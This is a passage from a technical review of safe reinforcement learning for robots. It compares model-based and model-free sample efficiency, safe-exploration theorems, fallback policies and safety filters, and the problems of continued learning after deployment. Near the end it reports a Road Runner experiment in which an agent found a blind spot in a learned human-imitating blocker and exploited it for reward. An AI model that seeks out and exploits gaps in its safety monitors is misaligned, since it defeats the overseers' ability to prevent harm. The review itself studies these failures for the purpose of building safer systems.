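| Jayant and Bhatnagar | PPO-Lagrangian's final reward on two Goal tasks | 450,000 | About 2 million (PPO-Lagrangian) | About 60% fewer with a model | Learned model |
| Paolo and colleagues | A reward of 1.6 | 1,360–1,600 | 24,000–87,000 (CPO, PPO- and TRPO-Lagrangian) | 1.1–1.4% of steps, against 3.7–5.4% | Learned model, constrained planner |
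| Bagci and colleagues | None; fixed training budgets | 0.96 million | 3.81 million (CPO, PID-Lagrangian, FOCOPS) | 0 of 640 test episodes, against 163 for FOCOPS | Learned model, planner with safety filter |

None of these studies trained a policy to imitate a planner, so none compares the full method with model-free constrained learning. We can't calculate the combined saving by multiplying the separate ones, because the parts may save some of the same steps and an error in one part can cancel the benefit of another.

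### What each part contributes

Adding a learned model to CPO or PPO-Lagrangian reduced the number of steps by a factor of about 4 to 20. This is the cleanest evidence of the model's effect, but part of the saving may come from data reuse. PPO, TRPO, CPO and FOCOPS discard each batch after using it, while a dynamics model can train on every step the agent has ever taken.

SAC-Lagrangian is model-free but also reuses old data, and none of the five studies included it or a similar method among its constrained baselines. If SAC-Lagrangian needed a fifth as many steps as PPO-Lagrangian, and a model-based method needed a tenth as many, the model would account for only a factor of two. The published ratios therefore measure how much a whole system saves over on-policy learning, and probably overstate the contribution of the model's predictions.

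Constrained planning mainly reduces the rate of violations. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the robust planner had 2.6 to 20 times fewer violations than the other planners over the same number of steps. On Acrobot, adding a constraint to the random search cut unsafe steps more than 20-fold, but the search took slightly longer to reach the target reward.

An agent can also train a policy on episodes simulated with its model, instead of planning at run time. Jayant and Bhatnagar compared such a policy with safe-LOOP, which plans with a learned model and adds a learned estimate of the reward beyond the planning horizon. After the same 450,000 steps on the Goal tasks, their policy earned more reward with a similar number of violations, and it took much less computing time. On a simulated radio-controlled car, the two methods did about equally well. In tests of SPOWL, which chooses between a planner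 and a policy at each step, no single method was best on every task either.

Bagci and colleagues describe SafeDreamer (2024) as combining a world model's predictions with constrained planning and learning, under a limit on cumulative cost. They did not include it in their experiments, so their results do not show whether CAP-WM does better than another constrained agent with a world model.

Imitation can also save steps, at least without a safety constraint. BMPC, which trains its policy on the planner's actions, needed a quarter as many steps as TD-MPC2 on difficult running tasks. Both methods learn a model and plan with it, so the model alone does not explain the difference. The saving may not carry over to tasks with a safety constraint, because BMPC's policy learned from a planner that could take any risk that increased reward.

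### When the saving matters

Saving steps matters little if the resulting policy is much worse. In these experiments, the model-based methods generally earned about as much reward as their constrained model-free baselines, or more. Zanger and colleagues found that CMBPO reached higher final rewards than the model-free methods in some cases, possibly because it explored more by briefly exceeding the limit. Liu and colleagues' robust planner earned slightly less than the planners with a penalty, which took more risks. A worse policy is a greater concern for complex robots, since an inaccurate model can limit the policy's reward however long it trains.

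Planning also replaces real steps with computation. If each of 5,000 planned actions takes 128,000 predictions, Liu and colleagues' agent makes up to 640 million predictions to avoid about 4 million real steps. This is worthwhile for a fragile robot but not in a fast simulator. The amount of computation depends on the task, however. The random search of Paolo and colleagues needed only about 1,000 predictions per action, and a policy trained on imagined episodes needs no search when it acts.

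Parallel simulation runs environment steps so quickly that the saving may not matter. Bagci and colleagues' training runs took between 2 and 20 hours on a single graphics processor, even though the model-free agents took up to 11.5 million steps. A single physical robot acting 15 times a second, however, would need about 71 hours for the 3.81 million steps of the model-free peg insertion runs, and 18 hours for the world model's 0.96 million. For the nut, the model-free training would take almost nine days. These estimates exclude the time needed to reset the parts after each attempt.

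In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the ratio between the two training times is much larger. At 50 actions a second, 10,000 steps take just over three minutes, while 4 million take 22 hours. But a short run can still contain more violations than a physical robot can survive. In the safest of Zanger and colleagues' tasks, the model-based agent had a total safety cost of 18,000, with 1 added for each step too close to a wall and 1 for each fall.

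## What would guarantee safety while the agent is still learning?

Learning from fewer steps reduces accidents but can't rule them out, because an agent may have to act before it has any evidence of what an action does. Suppose a robot has never pressed a certain switch, which might be harmless or might start a fire. The robot's choice depends only on what it has observed so far, which is the same in both cases, so it presses the switch with the same probability p in both. If the switch does start a fire, the probability of a fire is also p. To be at least 99% safe in both cases, the robot can press the switch with a probability of at most 1%, even if pressing it is the best action when the switch is harmless.

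A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the data fit both worlds equally well. The robot needs knowledge from another source, such as a wiring diagram, a simulator or someone who has pressed the switch before. Vignola and colleagues therefore call safe exploration without prior knowledge ill-posed. The methods in this section differ mainly in the kind of knowledge they require.

### Agents that try everything

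Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves what can happen without this assumption.

Their theorem concerns agents that are *asymptotically optimal* in every environment a computer could simulate. The expected future reward of such an agent eventually approaches the best it can still achieve from its current position. This is a weak requirement. An agent stuck at the bottom of a pit satisfies it, because no other policy would do any better from there. Even so, with probability 1 the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any way to destroy itself. The proof has four steps:

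1. Suppose the agent tries some behaviour a number of times and then never again.
2. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more try would bring the maximum reward for ever.
3. In that world the agent never collects the reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep returning to every behaviour, without end.
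4. If one of these behaviours destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

With ε = 1%, the chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7%. The theorem assumes that no strategy can earn almost the maximum reward forever in the true environment, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring.

The theorem gives no timescale, so it doesn't show that any particular robot will soon come to harm. It also applies only to agents that both treat every computable world as possible and aim to do well in all of them.

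A Bayesian agent, which acts on the probabilities it assigns to different worlds, may stop exploring before it finds the best action. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never gives a reward. Trying the second action at the first step is worthwhile, because its average value is 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first. If the second action still gives nothing at step 100, the probability that it never will is 99%, and another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

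They also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help, though it is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

### Danger that shows a few steps ahead

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 4 seconds to stop. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, planning 40 steps ahead is enough to foresee a collision with a stationary object while there is still time to brake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) bases a safety guarantee on this kind of limit on how far ahead the agent needs to plan.

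A state is *irrecoverable* if it is not yet unsafe but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. For example, a car may be too close to a pedestrian to stop. The method assumes that an irrecoverable state always leads to an unsafe one within H steps. The engineer has to specify which states are unsafe, but not which are irrecoverable, because that depends on the unknown dynamics.

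The agent then learns in a modified problem. Once it enters an unsafe state, it stays there for ever and receives a reward of −C at every step. Thomas and colleagues prove that the best policy never chooses an unsafe action when a safe one exists, provided that

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps and then brings −C for ever. A safe action can be followed by safe actions for ever, each earning at least r_min. Above the threshold, the safe action is always worth more.

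With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 0.106. Over the whole discounted future, this adds up to a penalty of 10.6, while the agent could earn at most 100. If the danger can take 100 steps to appear, C must exceed 1.73, and with 500 steps it must exceed 151. The discount factor makes distant penalties count for less, so a danger that takes longer to appear needs a larger penalty.

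The proof also covers a learned model, as long as the model predicts a set of next states that always contains the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If some action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action the agent prefers is safe. Far from the data, the set must be large to include the true state, so every action may fall below that value, and then there is no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the environment has no randomness.

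SMBPO, the algorithm tested, departs from the theory in two ways. It averages over an ensemble of models instead of taking the worst case, which worked better, probably because the worst case was too cautious and hindered exploration. It also collects its first data with a random policy, before it has a model to predict danger. The policy then learns by reinforcement learning, mostly from ten-step episodes simulated by the models, without a planner or imitation.

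Thomas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots. Three had to avoid falling over, and one had to keep its head off the ground. The method earned rewards similar to or better than those of four model-free safe methods and had only a fraction of their violations, though not zero. A larger C led to fewer violations but slower learning. In theory, every C above the threshold is equally safe, so this trade-off comes from differences between the implementation and what the proof assumes.

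### Demonstrations

Someone who can already do the task can show the agent which states are safe. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses demonstrations to limit where a planner may go. The demonstrations can be inefficient as long as they are safe. The task must start from nearly the same state each time and have a fixed goal, and the user must supply a test for whether a state breaks a constraint.

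SAVED plans with the cross-entropy method and an ensemble of five networks. Each plan of H steps must satisfy

$$\rho(x_{t+H}) > \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big(x_t, \dots, x_{t+H} \text{ all satisfy the constraints}\big) \ge \beta$$

where ρ is high if the last state of the plan is close to states from which the agent has completed the task before. At first those states come only from the demonstrations, and each later success adds more. The robot may explore new places on the way, but it must have a plan that leads back to familiar ones. The second condition sets the minimum probability that the whole plan is safe according to the learned model.

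Earlier work proved that the first kind of condition ensures the controller always has a valid plan when the dynamics are known and satisfy certain other assumptions. Thananjeyan and colleagues have no such proof for learned dynamics and leave safety guarantees to future work.

In four simulated navigation tasks, SAVED never broke a constraint. Given the same demonstrations, it made about as much progress in 100 training attempts as two model-free methods made in 10,000. Without the first condition, it succeeded much less often, especially with obstacles.

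The team also trained SAVED directly on a da Vinci surgical robot. One arm learned to wrap a thread around the other to tie a knot, while staying within 1 cm of the demonstrated paths. Over 75% of the 50 training attempts succeeded, and training took about an hour. The robot occasionally violated constraints, which is unsurprising because β = 0.8 allowed each plan a predicted violation risk of up to 20%. After training, the robot tied the knot in all 20 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. It took about 22 steps, compared with the demonstrators' 34.

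These experiments tested a learned model and a constrained planner. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the planner is too slow for high-frequency control and propose distilling it into a fast policy as a next step.

### A safe starting point and a calibrated model

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, prove that an agent can start from a policy known to be safe and gradually move to better ones without breaking the cost limit. The first safe policy could come from a simulator or from demonstrations. The agent also needs a *calibrated* model, one whose error bars can be trusted. With high probability, the true dynamics f must satisfy

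$$|f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(s,a)$$

for every state, action and episode n, where μ_n is the model's prediction, σ_n its uncertainty and β_n a factor that widens the error bars. For dynamics with several state variables, the condition applies to each one. Gaussian processes meet it if the dynamics are smooth enough and the engineer knows a bound on their complexity.

Every function within the error bars is a plausible model of the environment. ActSafe allows a policy only if its expected cost stays within the limit even under the worst of these models. To gain information, it then runs the allowed policy that could pass through the most uncertain states.

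For example, suppose the cost limit is 25 and a fast route past some hazards has a true expected cost of 18. At first the plausible models predict costs from 8 to 40 for this route, so ActSafe rejects it. The agent then drives safer routes nearby, and the new data narrow the range to between 14 and 23, so ActSafe allows the fast route. An agent that only pursued reward might keep repeating its best allowed route and never collect the data needed to allow a better one.

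According to the theorem, with high probability, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. After enough exploration, the agent also finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by such safe expansions. A better policy may exist that the agent can't reach, because learning about it would require trying policies that might be unsafe. The number of episodes in the proof grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

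The "safe in every episode" guarantee is also limited because it covers the expected cost, which still allows an occasional very dangerous episode. The SOOPER and SBSRL guarantees, described next, have the same limitation.

As and colleagues tested a version of ActSafe that uses Gaussian processes on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. It incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average prediction instead of the worst case was unsafe. ActSafe's caution reduced its final reward.

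Gaussian processes don't scale well to camera images, so for those tasks As and colleagues used an ensemble of world models and trained the policy inside it by constrained reinforcement learning. Untrained networks can't predict which actions are dangerous, so the agent had a warm-up period of 200,000 environment steps during which safety didn't count. They compare this to collecting data under supervision in a controlled setting. The warm-up made up less than 5% of all the data, but it was still 40 times as many steps as the random phase of Liu and colleagues' planner. After it, ActSafe had far fewer violations on Safety Gym tasks than the other methods, with slightly less reward than the best of them. The proof doesn't cover this version, because nothing guarantees that an ensemble's error bars contain the true dynamics everywhere.

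### A fallback policy

With ActSafe, a policy has to qualify as safe before the agent runs it. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the agent run a policy that may be unsafe, but hand control to a cautious one in time. Their method, SOOPER, computes the following quantity before each action:

$$\Phi = c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t)$$

Here c_{<t} is the discounted cost so far in the episode. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action now and follows the fallback policy afterward. The agent takes the proposed action if Φ is below the cost limit d, and otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action.

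Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 12, and there is no discounting. An action with an estimated future cost of 9 would bring the total to 21, so the agent may take it. An action with an estimated future cost of 14 would bring the total to 26, so the fallback acts instead. The agent takes its own action only if the fallback could still finish the episode within the limit.

The estimate is pessimistic because it adds λ times the model's uncertainty to the cost of every step. The proof requires

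$$\lambda = \bar C\, \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

where n is the number of state variables, σ is the size of the random noise, and C̄ is at least as large as the highest cost per step. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 5,900. An uncertainty of just 0.001 then adds almost 6 to the cost of a single step, so an agent that followed the theorem to the letter would hand over control at almost any sign of doubt.

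Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof requires a calibrated model and a fallback policy that is safe under every model plausible at the start. From every state, including dangerous ones the fallback would never enter by itself, its true expected cost must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy.

SOOPER improves its policy by reinforcement learning in episodes imagined by the model, without imitation. An imagined episode ends as soon as the switching rule would call the fallback, and the agent's final reward is a cautious estimate of the total reward the fallback would collect from there. If the fallback would collect 40 and the agent could safely collect 60 by slowing down before a bend, it learns to slow down. If no safe alternative is better, it loses no reward by letting the fallback take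 over. This learning causes no violations in the real environment, and it needs no Lagrange multiplier because ending the episode replaces the constraint.

The agent also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states. As its uncertainty falls, so does Q, and the fallback intervenes less often. According to a second theorem, if the dynamics are simple enough to learn quickly, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy grows roughly with √N. Four times as many episodes would then halve the average loss per episode. ActSafe's theorem has no such bound for the exploration phase, when its policies may earn very little reward.

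The experiments used an ensemble of networks instead of the calibrated model. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on five simulated tasks in which the fallback came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. It earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. In another test, the fallback came from 2 million recorded steps of the Point robot's Goal task, which is partly why the agent needed few new interactions.

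The team also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second. The car started with a fallback policy trained in a simulator and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, it ended with about twice the fallback's reward and met the safety constraint throughout. The constraint limits an average, so the car may still have touched a tyre.

The fallback can be a plan instead of a learned policy. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) uses a backup plan that leads to a set of states known to be safe. The filter searches for such a plan at every step. If it can't find a new one, it can search for a shorter one, because the rest of the previous plan still leads to safety. The paper also gives proofs for an uncertain model.

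Judging every action by what the fallback would do next can rule out safe actions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three related methods, points out that these methods evaluate the main policy short-sightedly, through the backup manoeuvre. SOOPER's rule does the same. If the fallback always brakes hard, the rule may forbid overtaking on an icy road, even though the main policy could overtake safely without braking.

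### Safety in every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues argue that penalizing uncertainty makes the agent too cautious. Their method, SBSRL, instead samples complete dynamics models that are plausible given prior knowledge and requires the policy to be safe in every sampled model. As data arrive, it trims each model to fit within the new error bars.

The proof needs at least one sampled model to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics. To allow for the remaining difference, the agent has to meet a stricter limit in every model:

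$$J_c \le d - \zeta\,\sqrt{n}\;\frac{T^2\, C_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

With n = 4 state variables, episodes of T = 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of σ = 0.1, the margin is 200,000 times ζ. If the margin can take up at most 5 units of a cost limit of 25, one of the models has to match the true dynamics to within 0.000025 everywhere. The agent would need a very large number of samples to be confident that one does.

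Under these conditions, every policy that passes the test in all sampled models is safe in the real environment, with high probability. SBSRL also assumes that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under every model plausible at the start. Without this assumption, the agent might have no policy it could run in its first episode.

SBSRL has the agent maximise reward under a second constraint, which drives exploration by requiring the total uncertainty along the agent's predicted path to exceed a threshold. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this constraint, the agent doesn't have to explore further. If no safe policy meets it, little is left to learn within the safe set, and exploration ends. Vignola and colleagues prove that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes, and that the final policy is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach safely.

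On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL with Gaussian processes met the constraint in every episode of all five runs. When the constraint was enforced only on the average model, the agent violated it on both tasks.

Like Wendl and colleagues, they also trained a version with neural networks on a remote-controlled race car, but they started from recorded drives of the real car. The safety cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres. In three training runs, the car earned more reward than its starting policy and stayed safe. A version that used only the average of the ensemble's cost estimates had higher costs during training. The theorem doesn't apply to the car, because the policy learned by reinforcement learning in the model and the networks were not random draws from a Gaussian process.

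### Filters learned inside the model

All three of these proofs require someone to supply a safe policy. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, needs only a definition of failure and some initial data, from which it learns a dynamics model and a safety filter. Unlike the other methods, it does not guarantee safety in the real environment.

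At each step, a filter network outputs a vector u, which divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones. An action a is allowed if

$$w^\top a \ge b, \qquad w = \frac{u}{\|u\|}, \qquad b = (2\|u\| - 1)\,\|w\|_1$$

and the filter replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. For a robot with a single motor and commands from −1 to 1, u = 0.25 allows every command from −0.5 upwards. With u = 0.75, only commands of at least 0.5 are allowed, so the filter would change a proposed command of 0 to 0.5. The length of u measures how restrictive the filter is.

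The filter network learns by reinforcement learning, entirely inside the model. It receives a reward of 1 for every step without a failure and a large penalty if the system fails or enters a region where the ensemble is too uncertain. A smaller penalty on the length of u discourages unnecessary restrictions. The main policy then learns under the filter, partly from real steps. The data from those steps enlarge the region in which the model is reliable, so the next filter can be less strict.

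The filter's value estimate also gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_F] \ge \log_\gamma \frac{1 - (1-\gamma)\,Q}{2}$$

With γ = 0.99, Q can be at most 100, and a value of 80 corresponds to an expected time of at least 229 steps, but only if the value is exact. The filter trains in the model, so its safety carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate, as Eisele and colleagues acknowledge.

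Dyna-SAuR was tested in simulation on a cart with a pole and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, with ten training runs each. It had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than three other methods: PPO-Lagrangian, an earlier learned filter, and a model-based method without safety measures. On the cart, it had at most one failure per run. It earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on the cart and about as much on the walker, but less than the method without safety measures on both.

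The failure count leaves out the first phase of learning. Dyna-SAuR started with an initial dataset. The two baselines that couldn't use recorded data first took the same number of real steps, and their failures during those steps weren't counted. The hundredfold reduction therefore applies only once some data exist. Progress on the walker also stalled, which Eisele and colleagues think is because the reliable region is hard to expand when there are many state variables.

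As and colleagues object that filters can lead to arbitrarily poor exploration, because they correct actions without accounting for what the agent needs to learn. The evidence is mixed. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), policies trained under two kinds of filter on Safety-Gymnasium tasks matched the baselines' reward and sometimes exceeded it. But those filters relied on a fallback policy learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which requires additional experience.

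A planner can also serve as the fallback. In *Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters*, Agha, Kayalibay and colleagues (2025) present CASE, which trains a policy by constrained optimisation with a learned model and uses planning-based filters as backup policies. They observe that constrained policies often fail to meet strict safety requirements during learning, and report fewer violations than recent methods that rely on constrained policy optimisation alone.

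### Would the guarantees cover an imitating policy?

None of these methods trains its policy to imitate a planner. SAVED plans at every step, and the others use reinforcement learning, mostly or entirely inside the learned model. But some of the proofs don't depend on how the policy was trained, so they could also apply to a policy that imitates a constrained planner.

| Method | Source of the agent's actions | Would the safety proof cover an imitating policy? |
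|---|---|---|
| SMBPO | Policy trained mostly in the model | No, only the action with the best worst-case value |
| SAVED | Planner | There is no proof |
| ActSafe | Policy trained in the model | Yes, if the imitating policy passes the worst-case test |
| SOOPER | Policy trained in the model, and a fallback | Yes, while the switching rule and fallback remain in place |
| SBSRL | Policy trained in the model | Yes, if the imitating policy passes the test in every sampled model |
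| Dyna-SAuR | Policy trained with model and real data, and a filter | There is no proof for the real environment |

SOOPER's safety theorem is the easiest to reuse. The switching rule checks each action before the agent takes it, so a policy that imitates the planner badly would only make the fallback act more often. The check needs one estimate from a critic network instead of a search, so it would preserve most of the speed gained by imitation. The theorem about lost reward would not carry over, because it assumes the policy maximises SOOPER's own objective, which includes an exploration bonus.

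ActSafe and SBSRL test the whole policy before it runs, so the imitating policy would have to pass the test itself. ActSafe's theory includes a bound on how much more a policy can cost than a similar one that is known to be safe. If the two policies' actions differ by e in every state that the safe policy visits, the extra cost is at most

$$T\left[\min(L_c\, e,\; 2C_{\max}) + T\, C_{\max} \min\!\left(\frac{L_f\, e}{\sigma},\; 1\right)\right]$$

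where L_c and L_f limit how quickly the cost and the dynamics can change with the action. Let T = 100, σ = 0.1 and the other constants be 1. A copying error of 0.01 then gives a bound of about 1,000, ten times the highest cost an episode can have. To keep the extra cost below about 1, the error would have to be no more than 0.00001, which is unrealistic for a neural network trained on a few thousand plans. Testing the imitating policy directly in the plausible models avoids this bound, but the agent would have to repeat the test after every update.

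PLATO avoided the problem during training by letting only the planner act, but that planner used the true dynamics. A planner that uses a learned model would need one of the guarantees above.

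## Can such a system go on learning safely once it is deployed?

The race cars in the SOOPER and SBSRL experiments kept learning on real hardware and met their cost limits. But they drove on a small course, the researchers had defined the cost in advance, and the obstacles were tyres. Conditions are much less favourable for a robot that learns in a warehouse or a home.

### What changes at deployment

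Benchmarks reset the robot after each episode, but a deployed robot that gets stuck under a shelf stays there until somebody pulls it out. Its next decision may then start from a state that training never covered. Some harms are also permanent, and a limit on the average cost does not rule them out.

Conditions also change after deployment. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues distinguish changes in the environment, such as new physical properties, from changes the agent causes when optimisation leads it to take actions its data don't cover. Memory can also become outdated. If an obstacle has moved but the model still has it in its old place, the robot may hit it even when the model predicts the robot's motion correctly.

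When a robot scratches a table or frightens a child in a home, somebody has to notice and label the event, because the robot does not receive the safety cost that a simulator provides at every step.

Finally, each update changes the policy that engineers have tested. If they watch 300 episodes without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the policy fails in fewer than 1% of episodes. Strictly speaking, they have to start counting again after each update. Wang and colleagues therefore treat deployment as a separate level of evidence. This level covers how often updates make the system worse, whether engineers can restore an earlier version, and how long the system takes to detect a fault and recover.

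### Three arrangements

Engineers can freeze the policy before release, let a planner act while the policy trains in the background, or let the policy act while it keeps training.

A frozen policy stays as safe as its tests showed if the tests were representative and the surroundings don't change. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found direct evidence that continued learning can undo safe behaviour. They trained a model-free agent to play the video game Pong and declared the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone. Even after mastering the game, the agent tried to enter the zone about 12 times per 1,000 episodes while it kept learning. With learning switched off, the figure fell to 3, and to zero when the agent also always took its most probable action. When the agent always took its most probable action but kept learning, the figure was 79.

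Saunders and colleagues blame *catastrophic forgetting*. Once the agent stops making a mistake, the mistake no longer appears in its new data, and further training overwrites what the network learned from it. The problem may be smaller for methods with a replay buffer.

If a planner controls the robot while the policy trains, the policy can't cause accidents during training. PLATO's drone crashed no more often than a drone flown by its planner alone, even when it moved from a canyon to a forest. But the planner needs an accurate model of wherever the robot goes, a cost predictor that recognises the hazards there, enough time to search, and a safe manoeuvre for when it finds no plan. If the model keeps learning, the planner's behaviour also changes with each update. Engineers can compare the policy's proposed actions with the planner's before they release the policy, but only in states that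 the planner visits.

If a deployed system acts on a policy that is still being updated, safety requires either that each new version pass a test before it runs or that a fallback be ready to replace any risky action, as in SOOPER. Either safeguard must remain valid when conditions change. Engineers also need a way to restore an earlier version, because data from a failure can enter the next update and make the failure persist.

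### Extending a policy learned from logged data

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, combine a frozen policy with one that continues to learn. Their method trains a world model on logged data to predict future states, rewards and costs. The first policy then learns by imitating the logged actions, each with the weight

$$w = p\,e^{\beta_1 A_r} + (1-p)\,e^{-\beta_2 A_c}$$

where p is the estimated probability of avoiding unsafe states from here on. A_r is the extra reward that an action brings compared with the policy's average, and A_c is the extra cost. Where danger is unlikely, the policy mostly copies the actions with the highest reward. Where danger is likely, it copies those with the lowest cost. With β₁ = 10, as in the experiments, an action with an extra reward of 0.1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average one when p is 1.

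Before going online, the method freezes this policy and starts a second one. At each step both policies propose an action, and the agent chooses between them at random, with probabilities proportional to e^{q/α}. An action's score q is its predicted reward minus its predicted cost, each divided by its maximum. After every episode, the method trains the world model and the second policy on the new data.

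This rule is not a safety filter, because the agent may choose the more dangerous action and both actions may be dangerous. If rewards are never negative, q lies between −1 and 1. With the listed α = 10, the agent would choose the better action with a probability of only 55%, even at the largest possible difference in q.

In a simulated, camera-based version of the Point robot's Goal task, the policy trained on 600 logged episodes had an average cost of 1.4. After 500,000 online steps, its average cost had fallen to 0.2 and its reward had risen from 18.7 to 21.5. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian still had costs of 45 and 29 after 10 million steps.

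In a harder test, a real Franka robot arm had to touch a target without touching any obstacles. The team recorded 200 remote-controlled movements, 50 of which included a collision, and trained the policy on them. They then changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target or the number of obstacles, and fine-tuned the policy on each new task. The table shows results from 20 tests per task at each stage.

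| Task | Target reached before / during / after fine-tuning | Collisions before / during / after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% / 45% / 65% | 50% / 40% / 20% |
| 2 | 30% / 35% / 60% | 50% / 45% / 30% |
| 3 | 20% / 40% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 20% |

Fine-tuning reduced collisions after very little practice, from 32 to 14 in 60 tests across the three tasks. But the arm also collided in 25 of the 60 tests during fine-tuning, which doesn't fit Cao and colleagues' statement that FOSP can learn these tasks with zero violations. The fine-tuned policy still hits something in almost a quarter of its attempts, which is acceptable among blocks on a table but not among people.

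The mix of safe and unsafe data also affected the final policy in simulation. When most of the logged data were safe, the policy earned high rewards but often broke the constraints, because the model had too few unsafe examples to predict costs well. When most were unsafe, the policy became too cautious. A deployed agent that behaves well collects mostly safe data, so its cost predictions could become less reliable if it trained mainly on recent experience.

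FOSP tests a learned model and imitation of logged actions. It has no planner that searches for actions at run time.

### Who supplies the cost signal?

For the robot arm, people labelled the cost by hand, as 1 from the moment the arm touched an obstacle until the obstacle stopped moving, and 0 otherwise. Hand labelling is manageable for 200 recordings of 80 steps each. But a robot that acts 50 times a second takes 1.44 million actions in an eight-hour day. At 0.8 seconds per label, the speed that Saunders and colleagues measured for Pong, one day's data would take 320 hours to label.

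Sensors can replace the person for harms they can measure, such as excessive force. For other harms, a classifier has to learn from a limited number of human labels. The timing of a label also matters, because a collision is labeled after the damage, whereas a person who stops the robot in time provides an example of danger without an accident.

### Human intervention and learned blockers

Saunders and colleagues built their method on such interventions. For about four hours, a person watched the agent play a slowed-down video game and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty each time. A neural network called the *blocker* then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the supervision permanently.

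The blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and in Space Invaders, where the agent was forbidden to shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, where the character must escape a coyote, it reduced deaths from 5 per 1,000 frames to 0.1. An earlier version had kept deaths low for 16 million frames, until the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where the blocker failed to detect the danger. Dying there let the agent replay an easy level for more points, so it learned to wait for the coyote. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20. An agent that maximises reward can thus find a blocker's errors, much as a planner finds errors in its model.

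The method's main cost is human labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervision time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where t_human is the time needed to judge one observation, N_cat is the number of dangerous examples that the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per dangerous one. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had the agent been that careful from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days to collect. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, they estimate at least a year.

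A robot should already be careful when engineers deploy it. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a model-based agent might learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined a blocker with a learned dynamics model. The agent explored at random for 50 episodes, and then a planner using the model chose its actions for 150 more. A policy initialised from the planner's successful episodes then continued with model-free learning for 1,000 episodes. A person blocked dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps before the learned blocker took over. The table shows the number of catastrophes during training on two small grid worlds.

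| Method | Grid with fire | Island surrounded by water |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planner, then policy | 49 | 100 |
| Planner, then policy, with blocker | 7 | 22 |

The blocker also learned faster from the planner's data than from the model-free agent's. On the island, after 1,000 labelled steps, the blocker trained on the planner's data classified 89% of test examples correctly and missed none of the dangerous ones. The one trained on the model-free agent's data classified 78% correctly and missed 4% of the dangerous ones. Prakash and colleagues think this is because the planner's exploration was more varied.

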